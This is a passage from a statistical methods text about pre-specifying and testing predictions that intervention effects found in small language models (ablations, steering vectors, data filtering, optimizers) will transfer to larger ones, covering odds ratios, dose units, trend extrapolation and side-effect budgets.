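Wang and colleagues explain the difference using a single training step. With learning rate *η*, the test loss changes by roughly −*aη* + *bη*², where *a* measures how well a step on the training data also serves the test data, and *b* reflects how sharply the loss curves. Suppose mixture A has *a* = 10 and *b* = 600, and mixture B has *a* = 8 and *b* = 200. At *η* = 0.001, A lowers the loss by 0.0094 and B by 0.0078, so A looks better. At *η* = 0.01, A lowers it by 0.04 and B by 0.06, so the ranking reverses. They saw such a reversal in practice when a slight increase in the learning rate changed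 which of two versions of a web corpus did better. They criticise *DataDecide* for training on every corpus with the same settings, since a team building a large model would tune the settings to its data.

All three studies compare training data, so their rates may not hold for removing heads, adding vectors or changing the optimizer. The *DataDecide* figure includes pairs of corpora that were nearly tied, where chance decides the winner. Researchers usually pick an intervention because it had a large effect on small models, and the direction of a large effect probably carries over more than 80% of the time. But some trends reverse, as Sabry and Belz found with their copying snippets at 1 billion parameters. A reasonable first guess is 80%, which researchers can improve by checking how often their own kind of intervention kept its direction from one small size to the next.

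### What a successful prediction is worth

These rates make it possible to calculate how much a successful prediction should count. The odds of the explanation against plain extrapolation are the probability of the first divided by the probability of the second. A result changes them as follows:

odds after = odds before × *P*(result if the explanation is right) / *P*(result if plain extrapolation is right)

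Suppose the explanation predicts the correct direction with probability 0.95 and plain extrapolation does so with probability 0.80. A correct prediction then multiplies the odds in favor of the explanation by 0.95/0.80, or about 1.2. If the two were equally likely beforehand, the explanation's probability rises from 50% to 54%.

Now suppose the researcher predicts a drop of 10% to 30%, with a 0.70 probability that the result will fall in this range if the explanation is right. If plain extrapolation predicts only the direction, its 0.80 probability of a drop can be spread evenly over all drops from 0% to 100%. The 20-point range then has a fifth of that probability, or 0.16. A result in this range multiplies the odds in favor of the explanation by 0.70/0.16, or about 4.4, and raises its probability from 50% to 81%. It would take nine independent successful predictions of direction to raise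 the probability at least as much.

The table adds two cases in which the forecasts of the explanation and plain extrapolation are related differently:

| Prediction | Probability under the explanation | Probability under plain extrapolation | A success multiplies the odds by | A failure multiplies them by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same direction as in small models | 0.95 | 0.80 | 1.2 | 0.25 |
| Drop of 10% to 30% | 0.70 | 0.16 | 4.4 | 0.36 |
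| Drop of 30% to 50%, when plain extrapolation also forecasts 40% | 0.70 | 0.60 | 1.2 | 0.75 |
| Opposite direction to that in small models | 0.95 | 0.20 | 4.8 | 0.06 |

In the third row the researcher correctly predicted a number but learned almost nothing, because anyone who had copied the small-model result would have been right too. In the fourth row a direction alone counts for more than the range of 10% to 30%. So the size of the multiplier depends on how far the two forecasts differ, and a number helps only if it makes them differ. An explanation too weak to give any numbers can still pass a demanding test if it implies that an effect will reverse or vanish where plain extrapolation would predict that it continues.

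The first row also shows that a directional test can count more heavily against an explanation than for it, since a failure divides the odds by four and a success barely raises them. Meehl made the same point in 1978 when he criticized reviewers for counting the studies for and against a theory as if they carried equal weight.

*Severe Testing* (Mayo, 2019) aims for claims that have passed good tests, which it distinguishes from claims that are probably true, so Mayo would not describe testing in terms of odds. The disagreement makes little difference to the design of a transfer test. On either view, the explanation should have a low chance of passing if it is wrong. When the alternative is plain extrapolation, that chance is 0.80 for the predicted direction and 0.16 for the predicted range.

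The probabilities are judgements, and researchers should show how much the conclusion depends on them. If plain extrapolation gave a 0.30 probability to a result between 10% and 30%, such a result would multiply the odds by only 2.3. The calculation also compares only two hypotheses. The result would support a different explanation that implied a 20% drop as much as it supports the one under test.

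An advance specification therefore needs two forecasts for each primary outcome measure, one from the explanation and one from plain extrapolation, and should state where they differ. For the claim that the first token's share of attention will fall under ReLU attention, the two forecasts agree, because replacing softmax with ReLU already removed the sinks in the toy models. But the explanation also implies that sinks will persist in a version of ReLU attention whose weights must still add up to 1. The toy experiments did not include such a version, so plain extrapolation from them gives no forecast for it. Researchers could train it as a third model and compare its sinks with those of the other two.

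## Predicting the effect at each dose and model size

Researchers can apply an intervention at several doses and to models of several sizes. The full prediction is therefore a function *E*(*d*, *N*), the effect on the outcome measure at dose *d* in a model with *N* parameters. Holding *N* fixed gives the response curve of one model, and holding *d* fixed shows how the effect changes with size.

For the model that agrees with false statements, let *E* be the percentage drop in agreement and *d* the share of the heads' output that the researcher removes. If two groups of heads with equal output cause the agreement, halving one group's output is a dose of 0.25, removing that group is a dose of 0.5 and removing both is a dose of 1. The whole-curve prediction for one model is that *E* will be 10%, 20% and 40% at these doses.

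The specification has to state whether the effect is a percentage or an absolute change. Suppose an intervention reduces a small model's agreements from 2,000 to 1,500 and a large model's from 5,000 to 4,500. Both fall by 500, but that is a 25% drop for the small model and a 10% drop for the large one.

### Choosing the doses

A good set of doses includes zero, several middle values and one near saturation, the point beyond which a stronger intervention adds little. At dose zero, researchers run the intervention's code with its strength set to zero. If the result differs from the unmodified model's, the code has a fault. The dose near saturation shows how large the effect can get. The middle doses show how it gets there, and this is where different mechanisms give different predictions:

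| Dose | Linear: 40*d* | Saturating: 50*d*/(*d* + 0.25) | Threshold near 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 10% | 25% | 0.3% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 33% | 20% |
| 0.75 | 30% | 37.5% | 39.7% |
| 1 | 40% | 40% | 40% |

The linear curve fits an explanation in which each group of heads contributes separately and the rest of the model adds up the results. The saturating curve fits one in which the model needs nearly the full signal to agree, so losing a little of it has most of the effect. The threshold curve (here 40/(1 + *e*^(−20(*d* − 0.5)))) fits a model with spare capacity, which keeps agreeing as long as it receives about half the signal.

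All three curves make the same prediction at doses of 0 and 1, so distinguishing these explanations requires a dose in between. At 0.25, the predictions are at least 9 points apart, and the standard error of the measured drop with 10,000 statements is about 1.4 points, so the test can distinguish them. A single middle dose may still be a bad choice, because the linear and threshold curves both predict 20% at 0.5.

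In practice, raising the dose past a certain point can also weaken the effect. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) added vectors for concepts such as Paris to the activations of 17 models. The effect rose with dose, peaked at a low or intermediate dose and then fell, because stronger doses degraded the models' output in general. Adding vectors this way is usually called *steering*, and according to *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026), people mostly set its strength by trial and error.

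Researchers can find the useful range of doses on small models by raising the dose until the effect levels off or the output breaks down. In *Genesis Steering*, Bodin, Aubinais and colleagues (2026) tested vectors that make a model refuse requests or comply with them, raising the dose in steps of 0.5, up to 12 on harmful requests and up to 8 on harmless ones. They reported the share of broken responses at each dose, so readers can see where the curve stops being meaningful.

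Testing several doses can also help show why an effect is weaker in a large model. In the saturating formula *E* = *Ad*/(*d* + *h*), *d* is the dose, *A* is the largest possible effect and *h* is the dose that gives half of it. Suppose a dose of 1 gives an effect of 40% in a small model, where *A* = 50% and *h* = 0.25, but only 20% in a large model. The large model may need a higher dose (*A* = 50%, *h* = 1.5), or the mechanism may matter less there (*A* = 25%, *h* = 0.25). At a dose of 4, which is possible for an added vector but not for removing heads, the effect would be about 36% in the first case and 24% in the second.

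### Making doses comparable between models

Removing the same number of groups of heads can be a different dose in models of different sizes. Suppose a small model uses one group to produce an output, and a large model spreads the same work evenly over four. If the dose *d* is the share of that output removed, removing one group is a dose of 1 in the small model and 0.25 in the large one. Effects of 40% and 10% would then fit the same line, *E* = 40*d*. The effect per group removed would be smaller in the large model, even though the effect at a given dose is the same in both.

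For an added vector, the problem is that activations differ in length. The residual stream is a running total, so its vectors tend to grow from layer to layer, and they also differ between models. The usual remedy is a relative dose:

relative dose = length of the added vector / typical length of the activations at that layer

If activations have a typical length of 50 in the small model and 200 in the large one, a vector of length 10 is a relative dose of 0.2 in the first and 0.05 in the second. A relative dose of 0.2 in the large model requires a vector of length 40. Raj reports the relative dose alongside the raw coefficient *α*, because *α* alone cannot be compared across layers or models.

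The same raw dose can be much weaker in one model than in another. *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs* (2026) measured the typical difference between a model's activations for different categories of clinical concepts, which was 18.1 in an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model and 666.6 in a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model. A raw dose that steered the Qwen model was about 0.02 times the typical difference in the Gemma model, where it changed 13 of 1,624 answers. A random vector changed 12. When the dose was set to the same proportion of the typical difference as in the Qwen model, it changed 118. Without the count of changed answers, a reader could have taken the first Gemma result as evidence that the explanation fails in that model, when the model had received almost no dose.

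Too high a dose can also mislead, even within one model. In *Look Before You Steer* (2026), the typical activation length in a 2-billion-parameter model rose from about 75 at layer 22 to about 188 at layer 24. The same coefficients therefore produced a dose about 2.5 times as large at layer 24, and the response curve collapsed because the output became incoherent.

"Typical length" also needs a definition, because some tokens, such as attention sinks, can have enormous activations. If 99 tokens have activations of length 100 and a sink has one of length 5,000, the mean is 149 but the median is 100. Researchers can use the median, which is safer, or leave the sink out of the calculation. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) scales the vector to each token's own activation instead of an average, with doses from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. Under that rule, the sink would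 receive a huge vector unless researchers exempted it.

An alternative is to express the dose as a multiple of the natural contrast, which is the difference between the model's average activations for two kinds of text. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026) steered a model with the contrast between frightening and neutral scenes. This contrast had a length of 33 to 59, and the activations had a length of 244 to 391. A dose of 1 relative to the activations would have been about seven times as large as the contrast.

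The two units can rank the same interventions differently. Across the Qwen3 models that Wu and colleagues compared, the natural contrast ranged from 12% to 27% of the activation length and did not rise or fall steadily with model size. Doses that are equal in one unit could therefore differ between two models by a factor of more than two in the other. If researchers explain the effect by how far the activation moves from one kind of text towards another, the natural contrast is the better unit. If their explanation doesn't address this, they can use the activation length for the prediction and report the dose in both units.

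It also helps to record the raw dose the model received. Bodin and colleagues report doses on a nominal scale set at one layer, but they steered at another, so they multiplied each dose by the ratio of the typical activation lengths at the two layers. A nominal dose of 5 meant adding a vector of length 6.8 in one model and 5.7 in the other. They also scaled all their vectors to the same length first, so that longer vectors wouldn't look more efficient just because of their length.

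When an intervention edits the training data, researchers also have to specify whether they expect its effect to depend on the number of edited documents or on their share of the data. Editing 10,000 documents changes 1% of a set of one million but 0.01% of a set of 100 million. Larger models are usually trained on more text, so the two assumptions predict different effects as model size increases.

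### A forecast that a large model would fail to train

The best early example of a prediction across doses and sizes concerns failed training runs. Teams training large models had reported that, with settings that had worked for smaller models, the loss could climb and not recover, which is called divergence. In one such failure, the attention scores *z* grow so large that softmax gives nearly all the weight to a single token. This problem had appeared in an image model with 22 billion parameters, and its developers fixed it by rescaling the queries and keys, the vectors whose product gives each score.

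Wortsman, Liu and colleagues (2023) showed in *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities* that small models fail in the same way as large ones if the learning rate (the dose here) is high enough, and that the same fix works for both. Without the fix, the lowest learning rate at which training diverged fell as the models grew.

They then tried to forecast a failure at a size they had not yet trained:

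1. They recorded the largest attention score in each model's first layer at step 2,000 of a run that normally lasts 100,000 steps. Much earlier values were uninformative, and much later the unstable runs had long since diverged.
2. For each learning rate, they fitted a quadratic curve to these scores as a function of model size.
3. They noticed that every run with a score above about 10,000 had diverged.
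4. At a learning rate of 0.01, the curve crossed 10,000 at the next model size, 4.8 billion parameters. They forecast that this model would diverge.
5. They trained it, and it diverged. The largest score was also close to the value on the extended curve.

Because each learning rate had its own curve, the forecasts did not require knowing whether a learning rate of 0.01 is the same dose for a small model as for a large one. However, the method gives forecasts only for learning rates already tried on small models.

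High scores accompany divergence, but a high learning rate or a large model might have caused both. Wortsman and colleagues therefore produced high scores in a model with only 10 million parameters, by rescaling its queries and keys to set the largest score to about a chosen value. The loss began to get worse when the largest score was around 1,000. At 10,000, it was higher than the loss of a model with all its attention and feed-forward layers removed. This is good evidence that high scores themselves harm training. It also suggests that 10,000 is less a sharp threshold than the upper end of a range in which training gets steadily worse.

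By the standards of an advance specification, the test had several gaps:

- The paper gives no range for the forecast score, so "close" had no definition that the result could have failed.
- The threshold of 10,000 came from the same runs as the curves, and the transplant tested it only in one very small model.
- The forecast named one learning rate at which the 4.8-billion-parameter model would diverge and none at which it would stay stable. A model that diverged at every learning rate would have passed too.
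- There was one confirming run, and no dated record of the forecast that others could check.
- The quadratic was a convenient shape and did not follow from an explanation of why scores grow.

The last gap matters most in judging the successful prediction. Someone who knew only that smaller models had trained properly at a learning rate of 0.01 could have wrongly expected the next one to do so too. But extending the falling limit on the learning rate might also have predicted the failure, without any knowledge of attention scores. The score's value was harder to forecast than the failure, and the transplant supported the causal claim more than the large run did.

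Wortsman and colleagues used the same approach to look for a problem that was not yet well documented. AdamW, a common version of the Adam optimizer, divides each update by *g* + *ε*, where *g* is the typical size of the gradient (how the loss responds to each parameter) and *ε* is a small constant, by default 10⁻⁸. Gradients shrank as models and learning rates grew, and in the largest runs they were about as small as *ε*. The update is proportional to *g*/(*g* + *ε*), so it was then about half as large as it should be. At that gradient size, lowering *ε* to 10⁻¹⁵ makes the ratio almost 1, and raising it to 10⁻⁶ makes it about 0.01. In a 4.8-billion-parameter model, lowering *ε* improved the loss and raising it made training diverge. The formula shows that *ε* should be lowered, but the paper did not forecast how much the loss would change.

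### Optimizers whose advantage shrinks

A real effect in small models can shrink in larger ones. The optimizer AdamW adjusts each parameter separately, while newer optimizers such as Muon and Soap treat a layer's parameters as a matrix and adjust them together. Papers proposing new optimizers have often claimed that they train models up to twice as fast.

*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2026) compares AdamW with ten other optimizers. It defines an optimizer's speedup as the number of tokens AdamW needs to reach a given loss, divided by the number that optimizer needs. After careful tuning of every optimizer, the best speedup was 1.4 for models with 0.1 billion parameters and only 1.1 for models with 1.2 billion.

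Much of the larger speedups reported in earlier papers came from badly tuned baselines. In a training recipe that many of those papers had used, choosing a better learning rate alone made AdamW up to twice as fast. A claimed twofold speedup could therefore disappear once the baseline was better tuned, even at the same model size.

Wen and colleagues also fitted curves to 16 runs with AdamW and Muon and extrapolated them to 7 billion parameters. The curves predicted that Muon would perform slightly worse than AdamW at that size, reversing its advantage in smaller models. They did not check this by training a model above 1.2 billion parameters. Other developers had already trained a trillion-parameter model with a variant of Muon, which shows that such an optimizer works at that size but not that it beats a well-tuned AdamW.

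The decline in speedup with model size is in dispute. In *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) found speedups of about 1.4 times for Muon, Soap and a third matrix optimizer, Shampoo, at every size from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters when they scaled the learning rate and the weight decay (a setting that keeps parameters small) by rules derived for each optimizer. With the wrong scaling, the speedup quickly vanished as the models grew.

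A layer's output sums over all its inputs, so the same dose, here the learning rate, changes the output more in a wider layer. Adam's learning rate should be inversely proportional to the number of inputs, so a layer twice as wide gets half the rate. Muon's rule depends on the ratio of outputs to inputs, so its learning rate stays the same if both double. Applying Adam's rule to Muon gives larger models too low a dose.

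Small tuning errors matter because loss falls slowly with compute. Qiu and colleagues cite an estimate that loss is proportional to compute to the power −0.05, so a 2% difference in loss corresponds to about a 40% difference in compute. By the same rule, a loss 1.2% too high would reduce a 1.4× speedup to 1.1×.

Wen and colleagues used small models to fit a curve for how each important setting changes with model size, then extended the curves to 1.2 billion parameters. For AdamW, they checked the predicted settings against a full search and found that the loss was within 0.003 of the best. They report no such search for Muon, so Muon may have been less well tuned than AdamW in the run where its advantage shrank. The amount of training text probably does not explain the disagreement, since Wen and colleagues found that speedups grow with more text, and their speedup of 1.1 comes from runs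 that used a lot of text.

A prediction that Muon will be 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion parameters is incomplete without the rule for choosing the learning rate and weight decay at that size, and the amount of training text per parameter.

### Data filtering that grows stronger

Other effects grow with model size. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried to keep models from learning medicine while still letting them learn everything else, including biology. A classifier marked the medical tokens in the training text. In the strongest version, called removal, they replaced each marked token with a placeholder and did not train the model to predict it. They compared this with filtering out whole documents, in models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters.

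They measured the effect as a compute slowdown, which is the filtered model's training compute divided by the compute an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss on medical text. If a filtered model took 100 units of compute and an unfiltered one would need 2, the slowdown is 50. In the largest models, the slowdown was over 7,000 for removing tokens and about 30 for removing documents. Both figures rose with model size.

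A calculation shows why this measure can grow so fast. Suppose the medical loss falls as *C*^(−*b*) without filtering and as *C*^(−*b′*) with filtering, where *C* is compute and *b′* is smaller than *b*. The slowdown is then proportional to *C*^(1 − *b′*/*b*). If filtering halves the exponent, a hundred times as much compute makes the slowdown ten times as large. Rathi and Radford found smaller exponents after filtering. If an explanation let us predict *b′*, we could therefore predict the slowdown at every size.

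The same calculation suggests that a slowdown of 7,000 does not mean "7,000 times weaker" in the everyday sense. With the exponent of 0.05 used above, a slowdown of 7,000 corresponds to a loss about 56% higher, and a slowdown of 30 to a loss about 19% higher. The exponent for medical text may well differ, but these figures show roughly how much the measure magnifies differences in loss. The 7,000 figure is also uncertain because it seems to require extending the unfiltered models' trend below the smallest of them. If text grows in proportion to parameters, as it roughly does in compute-optimal training, the 1.8-billion-parameter model took only about 870 times as much compute as the 61-million-parameter one.

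Other measures confirm that token filtering had a big effect on the largest models. They scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss on science questions outside biology and medicine. But these questions could not be used to measure how the effect changes with model size, because smaller models did badly on them even without filtering.

Rathi and Radford also varied the dose. In models of 521 million parameters, they filtered between 3% and 50% of all tokens. Higher doses raised the loss on medical text further, but also raised it somewhat on other text. In another experiment, they flipped some of the classifier's labels at random. The filtering weakened along a saturating curve, sharply with the first added errors and then less and less, so two classifiers with slightly different error rates can deliver quite different doses.

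Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could be U-shaped, since a sufficiently capable model might learn medicine from the few passages that filtering misses or from material in its prompt. Such a reversal would be a good subject for a transfer test, because an explanation that implied it would lead to a different prediction from the fitted trend.

### Does steering get weaker or stronger?

For steering, two studies report opposite trends. Ali, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*, found that it weakens as models grow. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, found that it strengthens. The studies differ in almost everything else:

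| | Ali and colleagues | Billa |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Llama 2 chat models | Pythia models, without chat training |
| Sizes (billions of parameters) | 7, 13, 70 | 0.16, 0.41, 1, 2.8, 6.9 |
| Behaviour | Choosing to refuse a harmful request | Completing a prompt with a given word, such as "Europe" |
| Added vector | Average contrast, rescaled to the average length of such contrasts | Difference between average activations, added once |
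| Measure | Largest change in the refusing answer | Average change in the word's probability |
| Effect by size | 0.21, 0.09, 0.08 (from the fitted curve) | 0.011, 0.038, 0.022, 0.030, 0.037 |

Neither trend is as well supported as it sounds. Ali and colleagues fit theirs with *y* = 0.081 + 2.4*e*^(−0.42*x*), where *x* is the number of parameters in billions. The formula has three adjustable numbers, so it can pass exactly through any three points that fall and then level off, and a good fit is no evidence for it. Across the three points, nearly all the decline on this curve happens between 7 and 13 billion parameters. At 1 billion, the curve gives an effect of 1.66, but a change in probability cannot exceed 1.

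Billa's effect was about 3.4 times as large in the largest model as in the smallest. But it was already 0.038 at 410 million parameters, slightly more than at 6.9 billion, so there is no increase without the 160-million-parameter model. That model may not know many of the concepts. Billa tested whether answers were easy to read from the activations, and the 160-million-parameter model passed on 5 of 23 concepts, compared with 9 for the largest model.

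The measures could produce opposite trends even if steering did the same thing in every model. Suppose the vector always multiplies the odds of the target answer by 2.7. A probability of 1% then rises by less than 2 points, to 2.7%, while a probability of 50% rises by 23 points and one of 90% by 6. So if larger models start from a higher probability, the rise in points first grows with model size and then shrinks. Billa found a case of this with the word "she", which already had a probability of about 40%, so it had less room to rise. Ali and colleagues found that steering away from refusal worked better than steering towards it, and they suggest that safety training had already pushed the models most of the way towards refusing.

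The doses may also differ, because both studies took the vector's length from the model's own contrasts and did not match it to the length of the activations. In the Qwen3 models, the ratio of vector length to activation length can vary more than twofold from one size to the next.

Wu and colleagues tested how much such choices matter, using five Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. When they used a raw dose, a fixed layer and the target's probability as the measure, steering seemed to get steadily stronger with size. They then switched to a relative dose, chose the layer and dose on some concepts before testing on others, and measured the log-probability of the target minus that of a control, such as Paris minus Tokyo. With these changes, the effect rose by 0.31 for each doubling of size (95% confidence interval −0.11 to 0.73).

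That interval includes zero, but model size could still make a difference. Going from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters takes about 4.5 doublings, so the total change could be anything from a fall of 0.5 to a rise of 3.3. A rise of 3.3 would multiply the odds of Paris against Tokyo by about 27.

When Wu and colleagues kept the new measure but went back to raw doses at a fixed layer, they still found no statistically clear trend, so the change of measure alone was enough to remove it. Differences in measure and dose could plausibly explain why the Llama 2 and Pythia studies disagree, but so could the difference between refusing a request and completing a sentence. To find out, someone would have to steer both model families on the same behaviour, with the same relative doses and the same measure. Until then, neither study provides a good basis for forecasting the direction or slope of the size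 trend.

### Fitting the trend and limiting its reach

Researchers usually have to estimate the size trend for their own intervention. Suppose they measure the drop in agreement at one relative dose in five models, each twice as large as the one before. The drops are 31%, 26%, 26%, 20% and 19% at 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and 1.6 billion parameters. The best straight line is

drop = 30.4 − 3*x*

where *x* is the number of doublings from 0.1 billion. For 3.2 billion parameters, *x* is 5 and the forecast is 15.4%.

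The forecast needs a prediction interval, the range that should contain the result for one new model with a stated probability. The five drops scatter around the line with a standard deviation *s* of 1.55 points. A 95% interval extends on each side of the forecast by

3.18 × *s* × √(1 + 1/5 + (*x* − 2)²/10)

Under the square root, the 1 accounts for scatter in the new model, the 1/5 for uncertainty about the line's height, and the last term for uncertainty about its slope. The last term grows with distance from the middle of the fitted sizes. The multiplier is 3.18 because fitting the line's height and slope to five points leaves only three degrees of freedom. With many more sizes, it would approach 1.96.

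The researchers should also try another plausible shape. A curve in which each doubling multiplies the drop by 0.88 fits the five small models about equally well:

| Model size | Doublings beyond the largest fitted model | Straight line | 95% prediction interval | Constant ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2 billion | 1 | 15.4% | 8.3% to 22.5% | 16.5% |
| 12.8 billion | 3 | 9.4% | −0.1% to 18.9% | 12.9% |
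| 102.4 billion | 6 | 0.4% | −13.2% to 14.0% | 8.9% |

The choice of curve hardly matters at 3.2 billion parameters, but at 102.4 billion one curve predicts no effect and the other predicts almost half of the 1.6-billion-parameter model's effect. The interval does not cover this uncertainty, because its formula assumes that the straight line is correct and that effects scatter no more in large models than in small ones. The tolerance band should therefore be at least as wide as the interval, and wider if the two curves give different predictions.

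A line fitted this way only extrapolates the trend, so researchers still need to derive a separate forecast from the explanation. Suppose the explanation implies that the decline stops above 1.6 billion parameters and the drop stays at 19%. At 3.2 billion, 19% lies well inside the interval around the line, so that result would be only weak evidence against plain extrapolation. The researchers could narrow the interval by training more sizes, or by averaging several random seeds at each size if chance differences between runs cause much of the scatter. Repeating the fit at each of the other doses would show whether the whole response curve shrinks or only shifts towards higher doses.

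Researchers can estimate how far to trust the line by fitting it without their largest models and predicting the results for those models. A line fitted to the three smallest models predicts drops of 22.7% at 0.8 billion parameters and 20.2% at 1.6 billion. The actual drops were 20% and 19%, so the predictions were 2.7 and 1.2 percentage points too high. This supports extending the line fitted to all the models by about two doublings, to 6.4 billion parameters, though a single check is modest evidence. The successful forecast of the diverging run extended only to the next model size in its series. The untested forecast that Muon will fall behind at 7 billion parameters extends about two and a half doublings beyond the largest model used to make it.

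The specification should state this limit and the doses the small models covered. In this example, the researchers would give a number and an interval for models of up to 6.4 billion parameters. If the only large model they can test has 100 billion, they should say beforehand that the line gives no usable forecast at that size, and instead test a prediction that follows from the explanation without the line.

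## Limiting the damage the intervention may do

Researchers who strengthen an intervention until the predicted effect appears also risk damaging the model, and the damage can look like the effect even if the output remains readable. Suppose a model answers each statement with "agree" or "disagree", and agrees 80% of the time. An intervention that makes it answer a quarter of the statements at random lowers agreement to 0.75 × 80% + 0.25 × 50% = 72.5%, without changing how the model handles the user's opinion. If the model had agreed 30% of the time, the same intervention would have raised agreement to 35%. Random answers move a score towards chance, so this damage confirms any prediction that the score will move that way.

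Raj found a pattern that damage from the intervention could explain. A language model rated free-text answers from 0 to 4 for how much invented information they contained. Steering four models towards inventing facts raised the average rating from 1.86 to about 2.08, but steering them away from it raised the average by about as much. A researcher who had tested only the first intervention would have recorded it as a success.

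Excluding failed outputs can hide damage too. Raj dropped 12 of 288 sets of replies before scoring because at least one reply in each set reached 4,096 tokens without ending. The scores therefore leave out some of the worst damage, which Raj reports separately.

### The parts of a side-effect budget

A side-effect budget has three parts:

- The protected measures, which are tests of things the intervention should leave alone.
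- The allowed loss *ε* on each measure, in stated units such as percentage points of accuracy.
- The pass rule. For every protected measure, the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the change must be no lower than −*ε*.

Suppose accuracy on a protected test falls by 0.5 points, with an interval from −2.5 to +1.5. The intervention fails a 2-point budget because the interval includes losses greater than 2 points. It would have passed a rule based only on the average change.

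A rule that looks for a statistically significant loss is worse, because a smaller test is easier to pass. Raj measured accuracy on GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems, under 56 steering settings. Accuracy fell by 10.24 points on average, but with only 64 questions, the interval for a single setting was usually wide. The interval excluded zero in 14 settings, so the other 42 would have passed.

Medical researchers use a mirror image of the lower-bound rule to show that a new drug is not much worse than an established one. They call the allowed loss the non-inferiority margin. The US drug regulator, the FDA, explains the method in *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016). Researchers set the margin beforehand and calculate a 95% confidence interval for how much worse the new drug is. They conclude that the new drug is non-inferior only if the upper end of the interval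 is below the margin.

One of the FDA's examples is reteplase, a drug for heart attacks. Earlier trials indicated that the established drug, streptokinase, lowered the death rate by at least 2.1 percentage points. The FDA required evidence that a new drug would keep at least half of this benefit, so the reteplase trial had to rule out a death rate 1.05 points higher than with streptokinase, and it did.

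That guideline does not cover safety comparisons, but the European Medicines Agency (EMA) does in a draft, *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025), which calls them "non-inferior safety". Researchers compare a treatment with another drug, a placebo or no treatment to show that the treatment does not raise the risk of harm unacceptably. In a transfer test, the unmodified model takes the place of the untreated group.

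Both regulators warn that poor measurement makes a false pass more likely in a non-inferiority trial. An insensitive test, which tends to hide a real benefit in an ordinary trial, can hide a real loss here. For example, a model that already scores at chance on a protected test can hardly score worse after the intervention. The specification can include a validity check in which researchers run the intervention at a plainly excessive dose and confirm that the protected tests detect the damage.

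The allowed loss should be small enough that damage cannot account for the predicted effect. Suppose a model agrees with 5,000 of 10,000 false statements, and the explanation predicts that the intervention will lower that number by 20%, give or take 2 points, which is 1,000 agreements, give or take 100. In the worst case, every broken reply replaces an agreement, so researchers should allow at most 100 broken replies, or 1% of all replies. A loss on a knowledge test can't be converted into lost agreements in this way, so researchers have to judge how large a loss would make them doubt the result, and they should write down their reasons.

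### Raj's test of three budgets

Raj steered four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using seven behaviours, including flattery, refusal and resistance to being shut down. The protected measures were MMLU, ARC-Challenge (science questions) and HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation of a text). Raj tried budgets of 1, 3 and 5 percentage points on each, as follows:

1. Raj built a steering vector from one part of the data on a behaviour and chose the layer using a second part.
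2. At that layer, Raj tried four strengths in each direction and kept those whose lower bounds were within the budget on all three protected tests. Among these, Raj chose the strength with the largest effect on the behaviour. If none qualified, the model stayed unmodified.
3. Raj froze the layer and strength.
4. Raj tested the frozen setting on new questions. It survived if the lower bound of its effect on the behaviour was above zero and it was again within the budget on all three protected tests.

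The fourth step is needed because testing more strengths makes it more likely that a damaging one will pass by luck. A strength whose true loss equals the budget passes its test 2.5% of the time. If four such strengths are tested and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is about 10%.

Four models, seven behaviours and two directions make 56 cases for each budget:

| Budget | Cases with a usable strength | Survived on new questions | Survival rate |
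|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 9 | 37.5% |
| 3 points | 55 | 40 | 72.7% |
| 5 points | 56 | 43 | 76.8% |

Under the 1-point budget for lost accuracy, 23 of the 24 settings kept their effect on the behaviour, but only 9 stayed within the budget on the new questions. Settings therefore failed mainly because they lowered accuracy too much, not because the steering was too weak. The tests were too small to establish whether steering usually lowers a model's accuracy by more than a point.

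### How many test items a budget needs

Suppose both versions of a model answer the same 1,500 questions, and 8% of the answers flip, half from right to wrong and half from wrong to right. The true loss is zero. Each question contributes −1, 0 or +1 to the change in accuracy, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 0.08. The standard error of the average change is

√(0.08/1,500) = 0.0073, or 0.73 points

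If the observed change is exactly zero, the lower end of the 95% interval is −1.96 × 0.73 = −1.43 points, so the intervention fails a 1-point budget even though it did no net harm. A one-sided 95% bound, which uses 1.645 instead of 1.96, gives −1.20 and fails too.

To pass, the modified model would have to score at least 0.43 points *higher* than the unmodified one. A harmless intervention does this by luck about 28% of the time on one test, and about 2% of the time on all of three independent tests of this size. With a 3-point budget, it passes one test 98% of the time and all three 95% of the time.

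This could explain much of the jump in Raj's survival rate when the budget rises from 1 to 3 points, and the small gain after that. Raj acknowledges that low survival under the strictest budget may partly reflect sampling error. The 8% flip rate is only an illustration, since Raj doesn't report one and weak doses flip fewer answers. At 2%, the lower bound would be −0.72 and a harmless intervention would usually pass.

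The number of items needed is

*n* = *f* × ((1.96 + *z*)/(*ε* − *δ*))²

where *f* is the share of answers that flip, *ε* is the budget and *δ* is the true loss, both as fractions. The value of *z* sets the chance of passing. It is 0 for a 50% chance and 0.84 for an 80% chance. With 8% of answers flipping, the formula gives:

| Budget | True loss | Items for a 50% chance of passing | Items for an 80% chance |
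|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 0 | 3,100 | 6,300 |
| 1 point | 0.5 points | 12,300 | 25,100 |
| 3 points | 0 | 340 | 700 |
| 3 points | 0.5 points | 490 | 1,000 |

These figures are for one protected test. To have an 80% chance of passing three independent tests, an intervention needs about a 93% chance of passing each one. With a 1-point budget and no true loss, that takes about 9,400 items per test. Adding protected tests never makes it easier for a harmful intervention to pass, but it makes a harmless one more likely to fail.

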